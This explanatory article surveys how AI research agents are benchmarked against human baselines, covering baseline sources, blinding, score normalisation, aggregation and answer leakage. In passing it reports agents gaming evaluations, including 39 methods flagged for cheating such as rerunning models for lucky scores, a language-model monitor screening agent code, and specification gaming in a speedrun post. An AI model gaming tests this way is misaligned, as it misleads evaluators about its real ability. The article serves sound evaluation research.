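# Benchmarking AI research agents against published human expert baselines

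## What is compared, and what makes a test blind

An AI research agent is a language model that proposes ideas, runs experiments and revises its approach without a person directing each step. Developers and independent evaluators compare these agents with human researchers, mostly on machine-learning problems, where a computer can score the solutions. The human result used for comparison is called the human baseline, and it can come from a published paper, a competition leaderboard or people hired for the purpose.

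In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that their agents "outperform human researchers" at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model achieves with correct labels, compared with 23% for the humans. The 23% was the best result two of the study's authors got in seven days of tuning four methods from earlier papers. Unlike the agents, they were not trying to invent a new method, so "human researchers" is a generous description of the baseline.

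### The parts of a test

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to search for solutions. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in several scaffolds. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, produced a valid submission in about 18% of runs when the scaffold allowed a single attempt, and in 78% when the scaffold drafted several solutions, fixed their errors and kept improving the best one. A claim that a model beat researchers is therefore about that model in a particular scaffold.

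AIRS-Bench is a set of 20 tasks that Lupidi and colleagues took from machine-learning papers. In one task, the agent must predict how closely two sentences from the SICK dataset are related in meaning. The metric, or scoring rule, is Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predictions rank the sentence pairs in the correct order and 0 if their ranking is unrelated to the correct one. The agent builds its predictor from training data, which are sentence pairs with the correct answers attached. It can set some of these pairs aside as validation data to check which of its attempts works best. The evaluators compute the final score on test data, which are further pairs whose answers they withhold from the agent. The state of the art (SOTA), the best published score for this task, dataset and metric, is 0.854, from 2024.

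Test data can easily end up being used for validation. Wen and colleagues hid the test answers but let their agents submit to the scorer without limit, and they concede that the test set in effect became a validation set. An agent with this access can keep whatever scores well, including results that do so by chance.

### Where the human number comes from

Evaluators have five main sources for a human baseline: a score copied from a paper, a place on a leaderboard, earlier methods they rerun, experts they recruit, and unpublished work by a paper's authors. These sources differ greatly in how much is known about the effort behind the baseline.

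Copying a score is the cheapest. Lupidi and colleagues started from Papers With Code, a website that collected the best reported results in machine learning. They confirmed each number in the original paper, checked that the metric and the division of the data matched, and replaced the number if they found a better one. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) draws on the same website. Its builders began with about 380 candidates and ended with 48, after workers had spent 15 to 20 minutes on each paper's public code, trying to install the software and find the data. (That filter probably favours papers with tidy code.)

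These are sensible checks, and they help to establish that the number is genuine or that the code runs, but they don't show how much effort the original authors put into that particular score. A correlation of 0.854 could be the result of a week's work or a two-year project. A reader can't reconstruct the effort from the paper either, because researchers usually publish only the attempts that worked, as Wen and colleagues point out.

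Leaderboards and medal thresholds at least come from people who were trying to maximise the same metric as the agent. The best-known example is MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Its main measure is the share of competitions in which the agent's score would have won a medal. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) gives the best result as 17% in October 2024 and 64% in February 2026. But nobody knows how many hours each entrant spent, and a medal threshold depends on who entered the competition.

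Some public records have had much less attention than a Kaggle competition. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes agents trying to beat the record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one graphics processor. One reason for choosing this record was that people had put "some human effort" into it without optimising it very aggressively. That is a reasonable way to choose a test problem, but it makes a new record weaker evidence than one set in a crowded contest.

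Evaluators can also rerun earlier human methods. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), Lyu and colleagues give each of their 140 tasks at least three strong human baselines, including the state-of-the-art methods that they could reproduce. This tests the human and agent methods on the same data with the same metric, which a copied score can't guarantee. But if the best human method has no working code, it is left out of the comparison. Evaluators can report how long they spent on the baselines, as Wen and colleagues did, so that readers can judge the effort. Still, the people who tune the human baseline also report whether the agent beat it, which could bias the result even if they act in good faith.

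 Even an honest evaluator may stop tuning once the baseline looks respectable.

Recruiting experts gives the best-documented baseline. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. They average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They are new to the problem, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers and thinks its timings probably overstate how long an expert would need in their own job.

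*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI in chemistry and biology, lists what readers should learn about the people who provide a human baseline: how many there were, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, and how their test differed from the AI's. A score copied from a paper comes with almost none of this information.

The last source is work that nobody outside the research team has seen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished conference submissions and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results, a design they call a shadow evaluation. The agents had six days to work on questions that the human authors had worked on for months. The evaluators can ask the humans what they did. The agents' work is judged mainly by whether it is good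 enough for a leading conference, rather than against a baseline score.

### Who is kept in the dark

"Blind" can describe the agent, the assessor or the developer, and a test can be blind for one of them but not for another.

An agent is blind if it can't access the answers. Lupidi and colleagues remove the answers from the test data and also withhold the published score and the method behind it. DeltaML-Bench instead gives the agent the paper, its code and the published score, which the agent has to beat. Both designs make sense, but the first tests whether an agent can rediscover a good method, while the second tests whether it can improve one.

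Withholding a paper doesn't remove it from a model's training data, and Lupidi and colleagues themselves warn that language models often memorise solutions to benchmarks. The surest protection is to use questions whose answers aren't public yet. Kirgis and colleagues do this, as do the organisers of CASP, the long-running contest in predicting protein structures.

An assessor is blind if they don't know whether a person or an agent produced the work. Blinding matters much more when people judge a paper than when a program computes the score. The AI company Sakana submitted three manuscripts from its AI Scientist-v2 system to double-blind review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

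Blinding removes prejudice about the author, but it doesn't make the judgement reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the acceptances. For these reasons, Kirgis and colleagues gave up blind assessment in favour of reviewers who knew the question thoroughly. However, those reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

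Blinding the developer gets less attention. If the people building an agent can watch it fail on the test tasks and adjust the scaffold, some of the final score reflects their work rather than the agent's. METR guards against this by choosing and adjusting the scaffold on a small development set before running the agent on a separate, larger test set. Kirgis and colleagues used general-purpose scaffolds and allowed only changes that would help with machine-learning research in general. A published human method may have had the same unfair help if its authors kept checking their test scores.

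### Beating a number, beating people, doing the job

Reports that agents "outperform researchers" run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that an agent beat a published score. Lupidi and colleagues found that agents exceeded the published SOTA on four of their 20 tasks and fell short on 16. Even this claim requires checking how the agent got its score. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a later system that scored a perfect 1.0 on an AIRS-Bench task about working out what a pronoun refers to, where the published best was 0.962. The paper notes that perfect scores usually come from unfair solutions.

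A stronger claim is that the agent beat people who had the same task and resources. A published score rarely supports this claim because the resources differ, sometimes in the humans' favour. For example, the human score of 94.2% on one AIRS-Bench task, a set of maths word problems, comes from a paper about making large language models better at such problems. The agents had 24 hours on one graphics processor, and the newest pretrained model that Lupidi and colleagues provided dated from 2021. An agent that falls short of that score under those conditions may only have had worse tools.

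Recruited experts provide a fairer comparison. According to the overview by Gusev and Bernal Neira, agents from 2024 and 2025 outperformed human experts on AI research tasks under short time limits but did worse under long ones.

"The same means" has become harder to define now that researchers work with AI themselves. In the pilot study behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from one of two AI models assigned at random. People working with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight. A human baseline therefore depends on which assistant the humans had and goes out of date as assistants improve. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend comparing people alone,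 AI alone and the two together, and stating how skilled the people were.

The strongest claim is that an agent can do a researcher's job, which includes choosing a question, deciding what evidence would settle it and noticing when an approach has failed. In the shadow evaluations, the agents did all the engineering, but the human authors rejected both papers. Two papers are a small sample, and Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a failure is evidence only about one model on one date.

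But newer models have not closed the gap. In METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

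Mixing up these claims can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate an agent. An agent can beat a published score and still be unable to run a project. One that loses to every published score can still do much of a researcher's weekly work, such as monitoring training runs, which no leaderboard measures.

The difference matters in practice because AI companies have tied safety measures to how far AI speeds up or takes over their research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and plans tighter security and monitoring by then. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI faster.) After 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of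 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI has its own threshold for AI self-improvement, and judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the three new models reached the "High" level.

Beating a published baseline can't show whether a company has crossed such a line. Chan and colleagues think benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is. They want companies to also track more direct signs, such as how researchers spend their hours, how many researchers they employ and how much of their spending goes on computing power.

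## Setting reference points and scores

A reader can't tell from an accuracy of 91% whether an agent did better than people. To make that comparison, evaluators place the score on a scale with two reference points. The lower point counts as 0 and is usually a weak or starting solution. The upper point counts as 1 and is often the published best. The normalised score is the agent's position on this scale:

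normalised score = (agent − lower point) / (upper point − lower point)

An agent that scores 0.5 is halfway between the lower and upper reference points. A score above 1 means it did better than the upper point, and a score below 0 means it did worse than the lower point. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better, such as forecasting error, because the signs cancel. Evaluators can therefore put very different tasks on one scale.

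The practice is older than AI research agents. Researchers who trained programs to play Atari video games set random play at 0% and a human beginner's score at 100%. On this scale, the median human world record is 4,400%, according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). Rainbow, a well-known game-playing program, had a median of 200%, which was superhuman by the usual definition but far below the best human players.

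### Five versions of the scale

METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems, uses the formula unchanged. The starting solution given to every contestant scores 0, and a reference solution scores 1.

In AIRS-Bench, a normalized score of 1 matches the published state of the art, and 0 matches the worst valid score that any agent got in any run. Failed runs also count as 0. Before normalizing, Lupidi and colleagues convert every score s to −log10|s − s_opt|, where s_opt is the best score the metric allows, such as 1 for accuracy or 0 for forecasting error. After this conversion, going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, because each step cuts the error to a tenth.

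The logarithm matters most when the worst run is far worse than the published best. Suppose the worst run on a forecasting task has an error of 100, the published best has 1, and an agent has 10. The agent scores 0.5 with the logarithm but 0.91 without it, even though its error is ten times the published best. Lupidi and colleagues calculated both versions. When they dropped the logarithm, a task on predicting a molecular property moved from fifth easiest to easiest, and classifying pairs of SICK sentences moved from easiest to sixth.

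Because the worst run sets the lower point, adding one very bad agent to the study raises the scores of all other agents below the published best, even though their results haven't changed. The logarithm is also undefined at a perfect score, so AIRA_2's 1.0 on a pronoun task would count as infinitely good.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes five recent conference papers, removes the new method from each paper's code and has an agent try to beat the older methods that remain. It divides the agent's score by the paper's SOTA score, which puts the lower reference point at a raw score of zero. This can make a poor result look good. In one task, a model has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones. The agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy and the paper's method gets 88.0%, so the ratio is 0.91. But the agent had started with code for an older method that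 gets 86.8%. On a scale where that older method scores 0 and the paper's method scores 1, the agent scores about −5. Garikaparthi and colleagues warn that many of their ratios above 0.9 come from scores below the baseline they supplied.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced performance gap recovered (PGR), the measure behind Anthropic's 97%. Its lower reference point is the weak model's score, and its upper reference point is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels, called the strong ceiling. Human performance sets neither point, so the 23% that people reached in the study by Wen and colleagues is just another score on the scale.

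A PGR from one task doesn't carry over to another. Burns and colleagues often recovered more than half of the gap on language tests with their largest models by simply training on the weak model's labels. They usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. PGR is also misleading when the weak model beats the strong ceiling, because the denominator is then negative and a better method gets a lower PGR. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports such a case on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, where the weak model scored 89.4% and the ceiling was 89.1%.

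In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set the upper reference point at the highest score the metric allows. Their agents train small models to stop behaviours such as deception and flattery. The "closed fraction" for each benchmark is 0 if the trained model is no better than before and 1 if it reaches that highest score. This formula doesn't use a human score either, but the researchers score human ideas on the same scale.

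### One result on every scale

If a baseline method has 80% accuracy, the published best is 90% and an agent reaches 91%, the agent's linear score is 11/10, or 1.10. PGR is also 1.10 if the weak model scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%. A perfect score is 20 points above the baseline, so the closed fraction is 11/20, or 0.55. On the logarithmic scale, the errors are 20%, 10% and 9%, so the score is log(20/9) divided by log(20/10), or about 1.15.

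Now suppose someone retunes the baseline method and gets it to 88%. The agent and the published best are as good as before, but most of the scores change.

| Scale | Baseline at 80% | Baseline at 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11/10 = 1.10 | 3/2 = 1.50 |
| Logarithm of the error | 1.15 | 1.58 |
| Ratio to the published best | 91/90 = 1.01 | 91/90 = 1.01 |
| Share of the gap to perfect | 11/20 = 0.55 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

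The better baseline makes the agent's one-point lead look larger on the linear scale, because the lead is now half the gap between the reference points. It also makes a loss look larger, so an agent at 89% would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. On the scale that ends at perfection, the agent's score drops because the retuned baseline already achieves much of the agent's apparent improvement. A developer who wants a high closed fraction therefore has a reason to leave the baseline badly tuned.

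The two scales agree once the human result is on both. The published best closes 0.50 of the gap to perfect before the retuning and 0.17 after it. The agent closes 0.55 and 0.25, which is 1.1 and 1.5 times as much, the same ratios as on the linear scale. The agent's closed fraction alone doesn't show whether it beat the published best.

We can't tell from these numbers whether the agent's lead is real. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the lead. An error of one percentage point in the agent's accuracy changes the linear score by 0.1 when the reference points are 10 percentage points apart, and by 0.5 when they are two percentage points apart.

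ResearchGym has a real example of a narrow gap. In a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series, the older method scores 0.448 on one metric, with a standard deviation of 0.013, and the paper's method scores 0.463. The best agent run scored 0.589, which is 1.27 times the paper's score, but its linear score would be 9.4. The agent clearly beat the paper's method on this metric, but the 9.4 mostly reflects how little the paper had improved on the older method. Evaluators can help readers avoid this confusion by reporting raw scores next to the normalised ones.

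### When nobody can reach a perfect score

A scale that ends at a perfect score is misleading if no method could reach it. Test sets often contain wrong answers, and a model loses marks for answering those questions correctly. If 5% of the answers in the worked example were wrong in unpredictable ways, the best attainable accuracy would be about 95%. The agent would then have closed 11/15 of the gap, or 0.73 instead of 0.55. An accuracy of 98% on such a test would be suspicious.

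Evaluators can sometimes measure the best achievable score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of machine-learning experiments. Because an experiment's score varies from run to run, even an ideal forecaster would make errors. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the size of these errors by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each. An ideal forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, compared with 0.61 for a forecaster that repeats the previous experiment's score. Models have closed half of the gap between these two errors. If the upper reference point were zero error instead, the same models would have closed only a third of the gap.

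### Final score or speed

All of these scales compare final results, but an agent can also reach a result faster than an expert. In the main part of their study, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models and recruited experts to design experiments for eight AI research tasks. They report a normalised score, with 0 for a naive solution and 1 for the best expert's result on that task. They also report a compute multiplier, which is the graphics-processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed.

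In one illustration, a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours instead of 40 and ends with a normalised score of 1.5. This makes it 2 times as good as the expert by compute multiplier and 1.5 times as good by final score. The difference between the two measures is much bigger across many models. The compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final score relative to the expert has doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

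Writers can measure an agent's lead over experts by final score or by time saved, and neither measure is wrong. Improvements usually get harder to find late in a project, so a small lead in the final score can correspond to a large saving of time. A claim about how quickly agents are overtaking experts therefore depends heavily on which measure the writer picked.

### Combining runs and tasks

Most benchmarks have several tasks, so evaluators have to combine the scores. For example, two agents might be tested on ten tasks, with the human baseline at 1 on each. Agent A scores 1.1 on every task, while Agent B scores 6.5 on one task and 0.5 on the other nine.

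| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Median | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean with each score capped at 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| Share of tasks won against the human baseline | 100% | 10% |

The agents have the same mean score, which is above the human score, even though Agent B lost to people nine times out of ten. Atari scores have the same problem. Rainbow's median was 200%, but very high scores on a few games raised its mean to 800%.

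*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that developers can raise the median by tuning their program on the games whose scores are near the middle. The interquartile mean is another option, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. But *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that almost all runs of certain games, such as Boxing and Krull, were in the top quarter. Dropping that quarter effectively removes those games from the benchmark.

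Capping each score at 1, as *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does, prevents one very high score from offsetting many low ones. A related measure, the optimality gap, averages how far the scores fall short of 1. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024) explains that this measure disregards superhuman performance as irrelevant. That may be fine for video games, but in research, a result far beyond the published best may be the most valuable thing an agent produces, so benchmarks should report an uncapped score alongside the capped one.

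The geometric mean multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. Chen and colleagues chose it because their agents have to improve three to five benchmarks at once. If any benchmark is at or below its starting level, the overall score is zero, so an agent gains nothing by fixing three benchmarks and neglecting the fourth. This makes sense as a target for an agent, but as a summary of results it can't distinguish an agent that failed on one benchmark from an agent that failed on all of them.

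Jaffe and Sherburn avoid the zero by counting a failed task as 0.01. With eight tasks, an agent that equals the expert on seven and fails one gets 0.56. If a failed task counted as 0.001, the same agent would get 0.42, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either value for a failed task.

Win rates and thresholds are easier to understand, and one huge score can't distort them. The share of competitions in which an agent earns a Kaggle medal is a threshold measure, and so is the share of runs that beat the supplied baseline, which Garikaparthi and colleagues report. But a win by a thousandth counts as much as a large one, and an agent can improve a great deal below the threshold without changing the result.

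Elo ratings, which come from chess, combine many pairwise wins and losses. Lupidi and colleagues treat each agent as a player and each task as a game, which the higher-scoring player wins. They give every player a skill value θ, chosen so that the chance of player a beating player b is 1 / (1 + exp(θ_b − θ_a)), and then convert the values to the chess scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Rated against the human baseline alone, Agent B would be about 380 points behind.

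These ratings treat the published SOTA as one more player. This player combines the best published results on all 20 tasks, and no single research group holds all those records. An agent rated far below it may still do better than most researchers would.

The way evaluators combine repeated runs of the same task can also favour one side. In ResearchGym, the average ratio to the published best is 0.39 over all runs and 0.76 if only the best of three runs counts. The best result depends more on luck as the number of attempts grows. If 150 methods all had a true accuracy of 90% and measurement noise had a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best measured accuracy would be about 92.6%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their best agent method, which was selected from roughly 150. A published record can have the same bias if its authors tried many versions and reported only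 the best.

### What a human baseline has to state

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which draws on guidance about human baselines by Wei and colleagues (2025), asks for more than who the participants were. Evaluators should give human results with the same kinds of statistics as the AI results, including the uncertainty. They should also report how much time people had, how much they used, which tools they had and what motivated them to do well. Badly motivated or rushed participants produce an artificially low baseline. Most of this applies to research tasks too, where a usable human baseline should come with the following details:

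- The metric and the exact data split, since scores on different test sets aren't comparable.
- The date. One of the four published bests that agents beat in AIRS-Bench is from 2020.
- The number of people and runs, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt.
- The uncertainty, ideally as a confidence interval or the spread between runs.
- The resources, including working time, computing power, money and any help from AI.
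- The people's expertise, how the evaluators recruited them and what they were paid.
- Any difference between the human's task and the agent's.

The people chosen for the baseline also have to suit the claim being made about the AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI, which is sound advice for any comparison. It also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits a test of general abilities but would be a very weak baseline for machine-learning research.

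*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks, reports most of these details. Two people attempted each task, which neither had written, with a soft limit of four hours and an AI coding assistant. The study presents each attempt as a point of comparison, not as the best a person could do. However, it compares individual human attempts with the mean of three successful agent runs, leaving out any that failed.

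*CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, is unusually open about how its tasks differ from the original ones. It took 24 of its 31 human baselines directly from the original participants' data. For one task it had to replace photographs with simpler images, which are probably easier to recognise. People would therefore probably score higher on the new version than the published human baseline, so comparing agents with that baseline makes their results look better than they should.

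Few reports are this careful. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI companies' reports against the STREAM standard and found that they gave many details inconsistently and left some out. Similarly, the core fields in AIRS-Bench's task files record the metric, the data split, and the title and year of the paper with the best score, but not the number of runs behind that score, its uncertainty or the computing power it took.

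## Preventing leakage and scoring submissions

An agent that has seen the answers can beat a published score without doing any research. Answers can reach it through its training data, through web searches during the test, through files on the computer it works on, and through the scores it gets back. Evaluators can block or restrict each route, but this usually makes the test more expensive, usable for less time, or less like real research.

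### Answers in the training data

Language models are trained on much of the public web, including papers, their code and often the test data. A model asked to improve on a 2021 result may reproduce a better method published in 2023 instead of devising one. Lupidi and colleagues took the AIRS-Bench tasks from results published between 2020 and 2025, so the training data of a 2026 model could include every paper behind them.

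One control is to use only tasks newer than the model's training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. This protection doesn't last, because each new model has a later cut-off. For example, the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that two recent models had already learned. Evaluators therefore have to keep replacing tasks, which makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

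Unpublished tasks, such as the conference submissions that Kirgis and colleagues used, are safe from leakage until the papers come out. But they are scarce, because evaluators need researchers who will share unpublished work. Outsiders also can't check the tasks, because they don't have access to them.

Evaluators who have to use older data can look for signs of memorisation. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested agents on eight datasets, most of them well known. They argue that memorised answers played little part, because the agents improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model. I think this is weak evidence against remembered methods, since an agent that remembers a good method may still need many attempts to get it working.

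 Bertran and colleagues accept that datasets from after the cut-off would be a better check.

### Answers found by searching

An agent with web access can find the benchmark itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on questions from well-known benchmarks and checked whether the agents had come across copies of those benchmarks, with answers, on HuggingFace, a website for sharing datasets and models. The agents had found copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 2% to 4% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

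When Han and colleagues blocked HuggingFace, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the overall HLE score by half a point at most. That effect is small, but OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini on HLE by only 2.2 points at the time.

These figures cover copies on a single website. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks anywhere on the web, using six medical benchmarks. Their main test agent, Tongyi Deep Research, opened pages with both the question and the answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a benchmark from 2022, but for only about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, from 2025. On MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% just after. Pages that contained the question but not the answer didn't reliably help.

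A high leakage rate doesn't always raise scores much. Gemini Deep Research, Google's search agent, visited pages containing both the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test. But it got 97% right without searching and 99% with searching, so the leaks can explain only about two points. Across the benchmarks, Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%.

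Blocking known sources is the easiest control, but it misses copies elsewhere. The search agent Valyu, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the MedQA answers. Its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, which is based on PubMed articles.

Han and colleagues also tried limiting searches to pages older than the benchmark. This lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, but the filter depends on dates that some pages lack. Turning search off stops these leaks completely, but it also prevents legitimate reading. Perplexity's Deep Research agent scored about three times as high on HLE with search as without it, and much of that difference probably comes from such reading.

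Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of documents, publishing their search logs and restricting downloads of the test data. A closed collection is harder to build for research tasks than for exam questions because reading earlier work is part of research, and the most useful paper is often the one that set the score to beat. Evaluators would have to remove that paper and every later one that explains its method, while keeping the rest of the literature.

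### Answers within the agent's reach

Research agents run code, so they may find test labels, scoring programs or reference solutions on the same computer. Benchmark designers usually keep these on a separate system. Bertran and colleagues left no validation examples in the agent's workspace. The agent could only send a model to a scoring program and get a result back.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, measured how this kind of separation affects an agent. They used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring the agent's attempts and 10% for choosing the final solution, and hid the labels of both smaller parts from the agent. The agent therefore trained on a fifth less data than competing systems could use.

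Hiding the labels helped the agent more than it hurt. On 30 Kaggle competitions, the agent's average place among the entrants rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. A version that chose its own validation data and reported its own scores was at about the 57th percentile after 24 hours and hadn't improved by 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise, since an agent that scores itself can get a lucky data split, or write a bug that produces a perfect score, and then build on the wrong solution.

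Isolation doesn't prevent an agent from training on benchmark material that it finds or recreates elsewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model read each method's code before it ran. This monitor rejected code that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model, and any later edit required a new review. The monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

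After the runs, a further check flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model to try to get a better score by chance. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. The count includes only cheating that the monitor detected, so the true number could be higher.

### From submission to result

With the answers out of reach, a careful evaluation has five steps:

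1. The agent submits predictions, code or a trained model. Predictions are easy to score, but evaluators need the code to repeat the work.
2. A separate program compares the predictions with the hidden labels and computes the metric.
3. The evaluators repeat the whole run, because an agent can do well or badly by luck. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran each task three times.
4. They compare the results with the human baseline, allowing for the uncertainty in both.
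5. They run a final test once, on data that played no part in developing or choosing the solution. In *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 research tasks, the agent sees only validation scores, and the final test takes place after its budget runs out.

An agent can score higher than the human baseline by chance. If an agent gets 91% on a test of 1,000 questions and a human method gets 90%, the difference between the two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than the one-point lead.

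Evaluators can measure the lead more precisely if they have both sets of predictions for the same questions. Suppose the agent alone is right on 30 questions and the human method alone is right on 20. The lead is still one point, but its standard error is only 0.7, because the questions on which they agree no longer add noise. A published paper usually gives the score without the individual predictions, so an agent compared with a score copied from the paper needs a lead nearly twice as large to provide equally strong evidence.

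The top submissions on a human leaderboard may be nearly tied. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined the ten best submissions on the public leaderboard of a Kaggle contest about photo quality. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the eighth- and ninth-place submissions differed significantly from the first-place one.

### How repeated feedback spoils a test set

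Hidden labels can still leak through the scores, because an agent learns a little about the labels from each one. An agent that can submit without limit, as in the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, can learn a great deal about them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading the result can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random variables and an unrelated random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. Following a common procedure, they looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that did so in the test data too, and let the 500 strongest vote on the label. The classifier scored over 63% on the test data.

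The 63% accuracy comes from about 500 of the 10,000 useless variables, which pass both checks by chance. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the test labels, but their combined vote is shifted towards the correct label by √500 × 0.015, or about 0.34 standard deviations, which is enough to produce that accuracy. The test data had helped to choose the variables, so a high score on the same data was no evidence that the choice was good.

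Errors in leaderboard scores can grow much faster with the number of submissions when submitters use earlier scores to choose what to submit next. If k models all exist before anyone sees a score, the largest error on n test examples grows roughly as √(log k / n). Blum and Hardt proved that it can grow as √(k / n) when submissions can depend on earlier scores and the leaderboard reports those scores precisely. With 4,000 test examples and 400 submissions, these formulas give errors of about 4 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constants.

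One solution is to reveal less about the hidden data. Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which compares a model's scores on the training and hidden data. If the scores are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ, it returns the hidden score with some random noise and uses up part of a fixed budget. This prevented the false result in the experiment with random data. But with the settings they used, its answers could be off by up to four points, too imprecise to confirm a one-point lead over a human baseline.

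Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions someone makes. The drawback is that the leaderboard also hides real improvements smaller than the margin.

Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 submissions from the photo contest through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. Because that contest had little overfitting, the test shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not how much it helps.

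The Ladder works best when each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This matters for teams of agents that share their results, like the groups of five in the study by Chen and colleagues. The scorer should treat such a team as one competitor.

Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback even further and told agents only whether each submission was the best so far. They allowed up to 50 submissions and seven improvements. About 14 million different sequences of answers could lead to the seventh improvement, but the possible error depends on the logarithm of that number:

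ε = √(ln(2N / δ) / 2n)

Here N is the number of possible sequences, n is the number of validation examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds ε. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence across all seven improvements, ε is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. On all eight datasets, the agents did at least as well with this restricted feedback as with full scores.

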